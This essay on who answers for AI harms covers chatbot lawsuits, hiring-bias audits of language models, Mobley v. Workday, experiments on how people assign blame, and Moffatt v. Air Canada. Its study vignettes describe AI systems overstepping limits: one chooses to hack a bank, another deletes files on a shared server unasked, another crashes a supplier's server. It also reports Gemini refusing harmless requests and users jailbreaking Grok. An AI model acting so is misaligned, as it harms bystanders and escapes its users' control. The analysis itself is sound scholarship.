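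The lawsuits over ChatGPT and suicide remain unresolved. In early December 2026, a San Francisco judge was overseeing 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI, most of them alleging defective design, negligence or wrongful death, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

### When a general tool is a good excuse

The best defence for these companies is that people can use a general model for almost anything. Nobody can list every harmful use in advance, and many harmful requests look exactly like innocent ones. A clothing shop might ask for a picture of its own fashion model in a different bikini. A novelist and a poisoner might ask the same question about a drug. A developer that blocked every request that could lead to harm would refuse thousands of honest users to inconvenience a few dishonest ones, who could often lie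 about their purpose or split the task into harmless pieces.

OpenAI makes an argument of this kind in a case over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. The strength of this defence depends on what he typed. OpenAI had nothing to act on if he asked only what any curious person might ask, but it could have built a system to notice if he described his plan.

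So the defence is strongest where an innocent user would have written the same words. It is weak for a request to undress a stranger in a photograph, which few people make innocently. If such requests were refused, the clothing shop would have to find another tool or prove that the person in its photograph had agreed. That is a small burden, and refusing protects everyone else whose photograph is online.

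This is also why the pen is a poor comparison. A pen's maker never learns what people write with it and could not stop them if it did. Grok is more like a print shop that takes written orders, draws what customers describe and hangs the results in its own window. The owner may not have time to read every order but can tell the staff which kinds to refuse. If a customer deceives the staff with a clever story, the owner has a fair excuse.

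Some users did get past Grok's safeguards with specially worded prompts, a practice called "jailbreaking" that SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids. A user who invents a new trick of this sort deserves nearly all the blame for the first picture that results, if the safeguards were reasonable. But Virginia alleges that users traded these prompts openly and that Musk's companies were slow to respond. A company can reasonably say that it did not foresee a new trick, but that excuse no longer holds once users have been sharing the trick in public for weeks.

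## Who answers when a model's output is biased and nobody asked for bias?

In every case of misuse, a user wanted something harmful, but in example B nobody wanted the recruiting assistant to give lower scores to applicants with certain names. To say who should answer for those scores, we first need to know where the pattern could have come from.

### How bias gets into a score

Bias can enter at every stage of building and using a model, starting with the training texts. These contain many people's prejudices, along with accurate records of unequal treatment. If people with certain names appear more often as cleaners than as managers, the model learns that association. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that some social groups are underrepresented in the data, and that developers are not representative of the world's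 population.

Developers then select from the texts. A filter that removes abusive language can also remove harmless writing by and about minorities, because some of the same words occur in both. When human raters compare the model's answers, they reward what sounds right to them. If few of them know how universities in Lagos or Manila grade, the raters may prefer an answer that overlooks a degree from there. Developers can try to undo such effects by tuning the model on corrective examples, but too few examples will leave the bias in place and too many may reverse it.

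The software firm in example B adds its standing instructions. If these ask for "suitability" without defining it, the model has to infer the meaning from what it has learned. The job advert inserted into the firm's template can also matter. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports tests of six models that anyone can download. Adverts in assertive, "agentic" language lowered the scores of female candidates, with an effect of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. Warmer language partly reversed this. Adverts with coded signals of exclusion lowered the scores of non-White candidates more, with effects between 0.65 and 0.76. But the main cause was a label that explicitly stated the candidate's group. Real applications often have no such label, so the effect may be weaker when the model can infer the group only from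 a name.

Even the order in which the recruiter pastes in the applications can affect the ranking. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked models to rank four candidates at a time and found that the one listed first gained about a tenth of a place. The effect is small, but a recruiter who always sorts applications by surname could disadvantage a group whose surnames mostly come late in the alphabet, probably without suspecting it.

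### Two audits of models as recruiters

Economists have long tested employers by sending them pairs of invented applications that differ only in the name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same test on 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a telephone interview.

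OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, returned a yes for White names 2.12 percentage points more often. An earlier experiment with about 83,000 applications found a slightly smaller gap, 1.6 points, among large American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine of them favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are weak enough to be chance. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most of the later models favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points.

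So a firm cannot assume it knows which group its model will disadvantage, and a White applicant could have the same complaint as the applicants in example B. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' tuning first reversed the old bias and then brought models closer to neutral, but they did not test this explanation, and a single model is weak evidence about 2023 models.

Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five current models about jobs, loans and emergency patients. For each area, they took 12 profiles and put each under 40 different names. Each model rated every profile from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected it, and ranked it in a group of four. The researchers had planned 36 comparisons between White applicants and other groups, and none showed a statistically significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and White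 names differed by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

They also found a problem with auditing a model by asking it to rank candidates. When the four candidates were identical except for their names, the models ranked them all equally. When asked what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. But the models also ranked candidates equally when the only difference was a hobby, so a tie does not show that a model is unbiased, and may show only that the candidates were the same. When the researchers varied the quality of the applications, the models mentioned a fairness test in only 2 per cent of cases, and their rankings became informative.

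Both audits found that recent models do not noticeably mark down applicants with Black names in hiring, but their results differ on whether some models favour them. Both used names as the only sign of race and gave the models short prompts, mostly with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Neither tested a commercial product with its own standing instructions. The software firm in example B could cite the audits as a reason for not expecting this particular bias, but they are no substitute for testing its own assistant.

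### Google's overcorrection

An attempt to remove one bias can produce another. In February 2024, about three weeks after Google's chatbot Gemini began making pictures of people, users asked it for German soldiers from 1943 and got some who were Black or Asian. Google stopped it from making pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained in a blog post that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not produce players of only one ethnicity. But Google had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

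This was a fairly good answer, because it gave the aim of the tuning and admitted the mistake. Google could give it because its staff had made the correction on purpose, whereas nobody chose the pattern about names in example B. Google still deserves some blame, since testing a handful of historical prompts would have revealed the problem before the launch. It would also have been responsible if it had done nothing, because image models were already known for drawing doctors as White men, and leaving a known bias alone is also a choice.

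Users could see from one picture of a soldier that something was wrong with Gemini, but a low score for one job applicant is almost no evidence that a model is biased.

### Who could have seen the pattern?

The results for GPT-3.5-turbo show how hard it is for a recruiter to notice this kind of bias. The model gave both candidates the same answer in 94 per cent of pairs. In 100 pairs, we would expect about four in which only the White-named candidate got an interview and about two in which only the Black-named candidate did. A recruiter could easily attribute that difference to chance, and real recruiters don't receive applications in matching pairs.

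Someone who tests the model deliberately can detect a gap of that size much more easily. By a standard statistical calculation, about 1,000 pairs would give a four in five chance of detecting it, and a software firm could run them in an afternoon. The table shows what each party in example B could have done.

| Party | What it sees | Could it have detected the bias? | Could it have corrected the bias? |
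|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, but not the recruiting product | In part, by trying general hiring prompts with different names | Yes, by tuning the model again, at the risk of a new bias |
| Software firm | Its instructions, and perhaps scores from many employers | Yes, by testing matched applications before the sale | Yes, by hiding names, changing the instructions or choosing another model |
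| Employer | Scores and outcomes for all its own vacancies | Perhaps, if it has many applicants and knows their ethnicity | Only for its own applicants, by no longer using the scores |
| Recruiter | A few vacancies | Hardly | Only by ignoring the scores |
| Applicant | One rejection | No | No |

Only the software firm could have both found the bias in the finished product and removed it for every employer, so it should be the first to explain itself. Hiding names might not be enough to remove the bias, because a college, a club or a gap in employment can reveal much the same information. The firm would therefore need to test the assistant again after any change.

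Responsibility is harder to assign here than in a case of misuse. In example A, the colleague can see the fake picture and knows that somebody asked for it. In example B, everyone involved can sincerely say that they never wanted to disadvantage anybody, just as the engineers of Latour's door closer never wanted to keep out frail visitors. Asking about motives won't help the applicants. They first need to discover that the output may be biased, and then ask who ran which tests.

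The harm can also be large even though each vacancy looks normal. If a tool with GPT-3.5-turbo's bias screened a million applications with Black names, about 21,000 fewer would lead to interviews than if the same applications had White names. Prejudiced human recruiters differ from one another, so an applicant rejected by one may do better with the next. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of ten recent models, warns that models' biases are correlated, so some groups are more likely than others to be rejected everywhere. A single employer could not detect this pattern from its own records.

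### Mobley v. Workday

An American court is considering whether a company that supplies hiring software can be liable for such a pattern. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's hiring tools and that every company rejected him. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

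Most of the tools in the case were not generative. Workday's *Concept* (2023), a guide for administrators, describes how Candidate Skills Match uses machine learning to compare the skills in an application with those in the job advert and rate the match from "low" to "strong". Another tool, Spotlight, grades applications from A to D, and a third, Fetch, finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday did not offer a version of Spotlight that uses a language model for grading until August 2026 (*Wednesday, 5th August*, 2026). The case is therefore poor evidence about bias in language models, but it is still relevant to example B because the relationship between employers, vendor and applicants is much the same.

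Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) reports that in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose but allowed a "disparate impact" claim to proceed. Disparate impact means that a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group disproportionately, so Mobley does not need to show that anyone intended the harm.

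The judge's reasoning relied on delegation. American discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer. The law firm Epstein Becker Green quotes her conclusion that, according to the complaint, Workday's customers "delegate traditional hiring functions, including rejecting applicants" to its tools. Workday could reply that a company that makes spreadsheets does not become an agent of every employer that sorts applicants in one. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*, explains that the judge accepted this about spreadsheets and email, holding that employers have not "delegated responsibility" to those tools.

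By Latour's test, an employer also delegates work to a spreadsheet, since somebody would otherwise have to sort the applicants by hand. The judge asked a narrower question, whether the task was deciding about applicants, which employers have traditionally done themselves. She treated Workday, a company that can give reasons and pay damages, as the agent, and did not make its software responsible for anything.

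Later rulings have mostly gone against Workday. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to pursue their age claims together, because they alleged a single policy of using Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025)). Workday objected that the group might number hundreds of millions, and the judge replied that if so, it was because applicants had plausibly accused the company of discriminating on that scale (People Matters). In March 2026 she held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive (2026)). In June she let claims under California law proceed, because an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination (Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*).

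None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminated, and Workday denies that they did. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools make no hiring decisions and "are not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics" such as race. This denial addresses deliberate bias but does not rule out accidental bias, because other details may stand in for protected characteristics. The plaintiffs point to employment gaps, which can indicate illness, and to Mobley's degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. They also allege that Workday trains its tools on employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes. If they are right, an employer that had hired few Black people could pass that pattern on to the software.

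Workday has taken steps that a careful vendor would take. A Workday datasheet on Spotlight's maker, HiredScore, describes balancing the training examples from each group and ignoring applicants' exact addresses and the names of their universities. Workday also hired an outside firm, Secretariat, to compare the grades that Spotlight gave to people applying for jobs at Workday itself. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* reports no evidence of disparate impact. But the audit covered only the five most popular types of job, around New York City, over six months, and Workday cautions that results may differ elsewhere. Workday could commission the audit because, as the employer, it had the applicants' grades, race and gender, data that rejected applicants don't have.

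On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the judge to let them sue on behalf of much larger groups, defined by race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the existing age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says that recruiters at hundreds of employers made the decisions and that each employer chose which tools to switch on, so a court would have to examine Workday's role job by job. It also says there is no evidence that its tools scored most of the 15,000, and that the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include anyone's age.

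Workday's best argument is that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the tools as from nearly 500 that had not. If applicants do equally badly without the tools, the tools may not be the reason. But a list of rejections cannot settle this, because it doesn't show what proportion of older and younger applicants succeeded at each group of employers. Even a small difference in those proportions could affect many people, since Workday's system receives more than 356 million applications a year.

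The argument about missing evidence is weaker, at least morally. Applicants cannot see whether a tool scored them, and the records that would show it belong to Workday and its customers. Examining each job separately might also hide a real bias, since one vacancy provides too little data to reveal it. The court may still have good legal reasons to refuse a class action, but a refusal would not show that there was no pattern of bias.

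### Responsibility for changing the system

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that for some injustices, looking for the guilty party was not enough. Her example, as Buddeberg explains, was the exploitation of factory workers. Everyone involved has an excuse. Some do not know about the conditions, some are following their employer's orders, and some say competition leaves them no choice. Young calls such an injustice structural because it results from many people's ordinary actions within the existing rules.

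In 2006 Young proposed a "social connection model" of responsibility to supplement the usual search for who is liable. In this model, everyone who helps to sustain an unjust process or benefits from it shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, and people with more power have to do more. Victims share this responsibility too, because they know the injustice at first hand and have the strongest motive to organise against it.

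Buddeberg applies this to AI, including models that learn from biased data and the poorly paid workers who prepare it. She also draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people are jointly responsible for discovering problems and making sure somebody is assigned to deal with them. Apel's point fits example B well, because nobody was assigned to test the scores for bias. The developer could publish what it knows about how its model behaves with different names. Employers could refuse to buy an assistant without test results, and could pool their figures to find patterns too faint for any one of them to see.

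The applicants' options are less clear. A rejected applicant may not know that a model was involved, whereas a factory worker knows how long the shift was. The people who joined the Workday case have begun to combine their experiences, as Young would have wanted, but only after Mobley sued and the court arranged for others to hear about it. Until somebody tells applicants how employers assess them, it is unreasonable to expect much of them.

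A more serious objection is that Young's model does little for people already harmed by an injustice. An applicant who lost an interview last year would learn that a large group of people, herself included, now had a duty to make next year's hiring fairer. She might reasonably want someone to admit to treating her unfairly. Young did not intend to replace liability, and Buddeberg says the model is simply less concerned with it. So Young can reply that the applicant should pursue the software firm as well. That helps if the firm was careless, but not if it tested thoroughly and missed a faint pattern. The firm might also use the model to avoid blame, by describing a bias it could have removed as a problem for society as a whole. Young's emphasis on power partly guards against this, because the firm can do far more about the scores than a recruiter can.

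Whether or not the firm was to blame, it could also help past applicants. An unchanged model can score last year's applications again without being influenced by its first scores, which a human recruiter could not do. If the firm has kept the applications, the instructions and the version of the model, it could change only the names and run each application several times to allow for random variation. It could then tell the employers which applicants would probably have scored higher under another name, and the employers could offer those applicants an interview for the next vacancy.

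## Whom do people blame when a model takes part in causing harm?

The rejected applicants in example B have most reason to question the software firm, but they might instead blame the recruiter, the assistant or themselves. Whom people blame matters because jurors decide who was at fault, and a company has less reason to fix its product if the public blames the users. Researchers have begun to study this by giving people short invented stories and asking who was to blame. The results show whom people blame, but people can blame the wrong party, as they do when they pick a scapegoat.

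### Who chose to rob the bank?

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments about the same crime. In the basic story, a user named Henry Brown asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Fifty people from Britain and the United States read this and rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame both fully. On average, they gave the AI 78 and Brown 45.

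The second experiment varied how much the AI decided. In one version, Brown told it to get money by infiltrating the bank, so he chose both the goal and the means. In another, he chose only the goal, as before. In the third, he asked for nothing but told the AI that he hoped to raise money for a political campaign, and the AI worked out that money would increase its own influence. The table gives the average blame for these versions and for two later experiments, which swapped the roles or added a developer.

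| What the story describes | People | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown tells the AI to hack the bank | 54 | 87 | 47 | – |
| Brown asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack the bank | 56 | 50 | 74 | – |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 52 | 49 | 73 | – |
| The AI tells Brown to hack the bank | 78 | 87 | 57 | – |
| The AI asks for money, and Brown chooses to hack the bank | 82 | 94 | 26 | – |
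| Brown tells the AI to hack the bank, and the developer had ignored a warning from its own tests | 81 | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Brown asks for money, the AI chooses to hack the bank, and the developer had skipped tests | 78 | 36 | 68 | 82 |

(The first three groups add up to 162 people, although Carro and Lagnado report recruiting 159.)

People blamed Brown more than the AI when he ordered the hacking, and the AI more than Brown when it chose the hacking itself. Whether the AI also chose the goal made no noticeable difference. Oddly, Brown's average blame rating was 49 even when he had asked for nothing, about the same as when he had asked for money. But people disagreed a lot about that case, and their ratings were spread more widely than if they had picked numbers at random.

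Example A, in which a user asks for a fake nude picture of a colleague, resembles the first version, so most people would probably blame the user more than the model. The case of the agent that crashed a supplier's server after finding a stray password resembles the second version. The shop had asked only for prices, so many people would probably blame the agent more than the shop. If a model cannot deserve blame, they would be wrong to do so, and both the shop and the developer would benefit from the mistake.

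### The same act by a human and by an AI

Swapping the roles shows how people judge a human and an AI for the same act. Ratings averaged 87 for a human who hacked the bank on an AI's orders and 47 for an AI that did so on a human's orders. When the hacker had chosen the crime freely, the averages were 94 for the human and 74 for the AI.

Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think of an AI as having less freedom to disobey. That would fit the control condition for blame, because someone who could easily have refused has less of an excuse. But swapping the roles also made the human a much stranger character, because he can hack a bank by himself and does so because a chatbot told him to, rather than just typing a greedy request. The earlier experiments that Carro and Lagnado review also had mixed results. People blamed self-driving vehicles more than human drivers, but blamed a robot less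 than a human for the same decision about farming. So it is too early to say that people generally blame machines less.

### Adding a developer

The developer in the fourth experiment was careless in both versions. In one, its tests had shown that the AI could plan attacks on banks, but it released the AI anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it had skipped tests that experts said could have revealed the problem. Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions.

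When Brown had ordered the hacking, mentioning the developer hardly changed the blame he received. When he had only asked for money, mentioning the developer lowered his average blame from 50 to 36. The AI's average blame fell from 74 to 68, but that drop could be due to chance. Carro and Lagnado conclude that the developer's presence reduced the blame on the user but not on the AI.

The evidence for that contrast is thin. Brown's drop was barely statistically significant, and the difference between his drop and the AI's was not significant. The researchers also left Brown's political campaign out of the new story. The first experiment did not mention a campaign either, and Brown averaged 45 there, so the developer may account for only about 9 points of his 14-point drop. But the new story had Brown go shopping while the AI worked unsupervised, which should have made him look worse.

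Brown's blame dropped more when the AI was described as two parts, although nobody was added to the scenario. In the fifth experiment, 160 people read that a language model planned the steps and a software tool carried them out. When Brown had only asked for money, his blame averaged 28, while the model's averaged 70 and the tool's 79. Latour said that an observer can describe a gun as one thing or as many parts, and here the choice of description seems to have changed how much people blamed the human. A company or a user facing a complaint could take advantage of this by describing the system as a long list of components. This may not help someone who plainly intended the harm, because Brown's blame still averaged 93 when he had ordered the hacking.

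Carro and Lagnado write that their findings run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, since people still blamed humans even when the AI had chosen the crime. But philosophers who believe in such gaps would also blame the developer in the study, because it was careless. They worry about a developer that tested thoroughly and missed a danger nobody knew of. None of the five experiments included such a developer. If people blamed even that developer, it would show only that they want someone to blame, as in Danaher's retribution gap.

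### Jurors who cannot blame the AI

An American court cannot find an AI system at fault, because the system is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how jurors who blame an AI would reassign that blame. They recruited 199 people in the United States as mock jurors and taught them to count as fault only careless or wrongful conduct that contributed to a foreseeable harm. Each juror judged two of four stories in which a victim lost $100,000 by accident. The jurors first divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and its deployer, which in these stories had also developed the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

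- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan makes recordings of an influencer's voice crying that she has been kidnapped, one of them with an AI system and the rest with ordinary software. A scammer plays one to her husband, who pays a ransom without phoning her.
- **Weight-loss plan:** A man with a kidney condition follows an AI system's diet and ignores its advice to see a doctor first. He also fasts, as a friend suggested, and the fasting puts him in hospital.
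- **Leaked manuscript:** An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to get feedback. The company trains its model on the file, the model reproduces long passages for strangers, and the author loses a book deal.
- **Data loss:** A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website. It deletes files from a server that he shares with a neighbour's shop, without asking anyone.

Of the 190 jurors who passed comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some of the fault at least once, mostly when it had contributed to the harm. For about half of the answers to each story, the researchers ruled out the AI, and the last column of the table shows how much fault then went to the deployer.

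| Story | Answers that blamed the AI | Deployer's share once the AI was ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | 15.6% | Nothing in 44 of 52 answers |
| Weight-loss plan | 9.5% | Nothing in 49 of 54 answers |
| Leaked manuscript | 39.6% | 25 to 50 per cent in 29 of 47 answers |
| Data loss | 37.1% | 25 to 50 per cent in 25 of 46 answers |

It was reasonable to assign the deployer no fault in the first two stories, because nobody could show that the scammer had used the AI recording, and a doctor testified that the diet was safe. The dieter himself received 64 per cent of the fault on average.

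Some jurors who blamed the AI treated it almost as a separate person. One gave it 65 per cent of the fault for the deleted files and gave the company none, reasoning that the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Yet the researchers had told the jurors that the company could easily have made the AI ask before deleting anything. Another juror also blamed the AI, but reasoned that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

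Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between believing that an AI has a mind and blaming it. Jurors who thought that chatbots could plan or feel pain were hardly more likely to give the AI a large share of the fault. However, the questions about minds were about the chatbots jurors used themselves, not the ones in the stories.

### Why the estimate runs from 27 to 73 per cent

Jurors blamed the AI in 97 answers. In 27 or 73 per cent of these answers, depending on how we count, some of that blame then moved to the victim or the user. Three jurors who judged the leaked manuscript show why the two figures are so far apart. All three first gave the author 10 per cent of the fault, the deployer 40, the editor who used the AI 35, and the AI 15. They then divided the fault again as follows.

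| Juror | Author | Deployer | Editor | Did blame move to the author or the editor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 55 | 35 | No |
| Second | 12 | 47 | 41 | Only if the deployer should have taken all 15 points |
| Third | 25 | 30 | 45 | Yes, on either measure |

The first juror moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. The second divided the AI's 15 percent among the other three in proportion to their existing shares, which raised the author's from 10 percent to about 12. The third changed the proportions and gave the deployer less fault than when the AI was also assigned a share.

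If the deployer ought to take all the AI's blame, any noticeable increase for the victim or the user counts as a shift. By that standard, Nguyen and colleagues found a shift in 71 of the 97 answers that blamed the AI. Blame rose for the victim alone in 23, for the user alone in 31, and for both in 17. In the other 26, the deployer took on most or all of the AI's share. If keeping the same proportions is fair, only 26 of 95 answers shifted blame to the victim or the user. This count excludes two answers that had put all the blame on the AI, leaving no proportions to keep. Out of all 389 answers that passed the checks, a shift occurred in about 18 per cent by the first standard and 7 per cent by the second.

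To choose between the two counts, we have to decide who ought to answer for what an AI system does. A company usually has to pay in full for its employees' wrongs, which supports the first count. American courts more often divide a missing defendant's share in proportion, which supports the second. Nguyen and colleagues endorse neither. Such an experiment can show that the author's share rose from 10 to 25, but not whether 10 was right. The third juror would do better to ask what the author did to deserve 25 per cent. He had emailed his novel to a few friends instead of sending a link that they couldn't download from, and he had done the same thing when the juror gave him 10.

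The design also forced jurors to give the AI's 15 points to someone else, because the shares had to add up to 100. But one party's responsibility doesn't necessarily grow just because another is removed. No comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still included, so we cannot tell how many jurors would have changed their minds anyway.

The exact percentages are not very reliable either. Jurors seem fairly consistent about which party was more at fault, but much less consistent about the size of the difference. When a juror thought that two parties had contributed to the harm by accident, the one with more counting against it, such as a duty to prevent the harm or the ability to do so, received at least as much fault as the other 84 per cent of the time. Shuffling the shares at random would have produced this result 58 per cent of the time. When the same things counted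 against both parties, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37 per cent of the time.

Finally, the researchers told the jurors how their percentages would turn into money. Some of the rules set a threshold, so that a victim with 49 per cent of the fault might recover about half of the loss, while one with 50 per cent gets nothing. One juror then lowered a victim's share from 50 to 49, but only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had learned only about rules without thresholds.

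The jurors who crossed a threshold never mentioned the money in their explanations. One of them raised the deployer's fault for the leaked manuscript from 10 per cent to 51, exactly enough to make it liable for the user's share too. In explaining the change, the juror assumed that the company had given the editor reason to believe the manuscript would be safe, which is not in the story. The juror may have been sincere, but people's stated reasons for blaming someone are not always what led them to do it.

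Real jurors might behave differently. These participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, worked alone and online, and read one paragraph per case. Jurors in a trial hear evidence from both sides and have to persuade one another.

### The nearest human

In 2019, Elish had already described a similar shift of blame to the nearest human operator, who ends up in the "moral crumple zone". Nguyen and colleagues see their result as related. By the broader count, users gained blame in 48 of the 97 answers, and a user is usually the nearest thing an AI system has to an operator. But victims gained blame in 40, and the writer whose novel was leaked had never used the AI, so blame can also shift to people who weren't operating anything.

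The bank experiments seem to show the opposite, because people blamed Brown less when the AI chose the crime. Perhaps operators take on the blame mainly when people cannot blame the machine, as in a courtroom. Neither experiment tested this, and the stories differ in too many other ways for us to be sure.

A survey also cannot show by itself that someone is in a "moral crumple zone", because the term implies that people blame them more than they deserve. A survey could measure how much people blame a recruiter who relied on biased scores, but not how much blame the recruiter deserves.

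### Who should prevent the next harm?

Experts place most of the responsibility for addressing AI risks on developers and governments rather than users. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks, including fraud, discrimination and cyberattacks. In this Delphi study, the experts answered in several rounds and saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons before revising their own. They rated how responsible each kind of party was for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose models had a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and users the most vulnerable.

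The mock jurors often assigned no blame to the company, but they did not necessarily disagree with the experts, because the two groups answered different questions. Saeri and colleagues used a mostly forward-looking definition of responsibility, based on who should address a risk, who is able to, and who contributes to it. Someone could consistently think that developers should do the most to prevent voice-cloning scams and that the company in the kidnapping story was not at fault.

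Expertise is also more useful for some parts of that definition than for others. A specialist probably knows better than a juror whether a developer can block a type of attack, but has no special authority on whether the developer ought to bear the cost. Each expert gave a single rating for all three parts, so we can't tell which part explains the developers' high scores. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried than other experts.

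The public seems to expect more of individuals. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues surveyed 960 people in the United States about the failures of an invented chatbot. In one scenario, a journalist asks it to proofread an article about a female chief executive, and it changes every "she" to "he". Many participants wanted users and the public, as well as government and industry, to help address the risks. The paper also cites an earlier survey in which American adults assigned significantly more responsibility for governing AI to governments and individuals than to corporations.

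One reason may be that people cannot see what developers do. Participants in the survey by Li and colleagues were widely aware of failures visible in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of those that begin with developers' choices, such as how they collect data. In the bank experiments, participants were told that the developer had skipped its tests or ignored the results. Few people learn that about the products they use, so developers probably receive less blame in practice than in these experiments. The applicants in example B would not blame the software firm for failing to test its assistant unless somebody told them that the assistant existed and had not been tested.

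## How do courts and statutes assign liability among developers, deployers and users?

A court can order a company to pay for a harm without determining who at the company or its suppliers was to blame. That happened in a Canadian dispute over a plane ticket, probably the best-known case about a chatbot's mistake.

### The airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada. The chatbot on the airline's website had suggested that Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively, but staff later said the airline did not allow this. Moffatt claimed the difference between the fares, 880 Canadian dollars, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*. Business Law Today reports that Air Canada admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but argued that the correct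 information was elsewhere on its website.

Air Canada's main defence was that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, quoted in Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), took this to mean that the chatbot was legally separate from the airline and "responsible for its own actions". It called that "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website, for which the airline was responsible. The famous phrase is the tribunal's summary of a broader argument, which would also have excused the airline for anything its human staff told customers.

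As the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) explains, Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. In February 2024 it ordered Air Canada to pay a total of $812.02, as Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* reports.

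Apparently nobody gave evidence about how the chatbot worked or who designed it. An outside supplier may have built it badly, or the airline's staff may have neglected to test it. Moffatt didn't need to know which, because the airline was responsible for its website either way, and the tribunal could find the company careless without identifying the individual at fault.

Few victims are in as good a position as Moffatt. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, attribute the result to a limited loss, an identifiable victim, a single cause and a competent tribunal, and doubt that the approach would work for failures involving several systems. Moffatt could also read the chatbot's mistake, whereas the applicants in example B, whom a recruiting assistant scored lower because of their names, never saw their scores.

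### California's ban on one excuse

California has since prohibited the defence that the tribunal understood Air Canada to be making. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of "any other person or entity".

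The law removes a defense but creates no new basis for liability. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which describes its effect better than Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's phrase "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that state law already made people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill", and a victim will usually still have to show that someone failed to use such care or skill.

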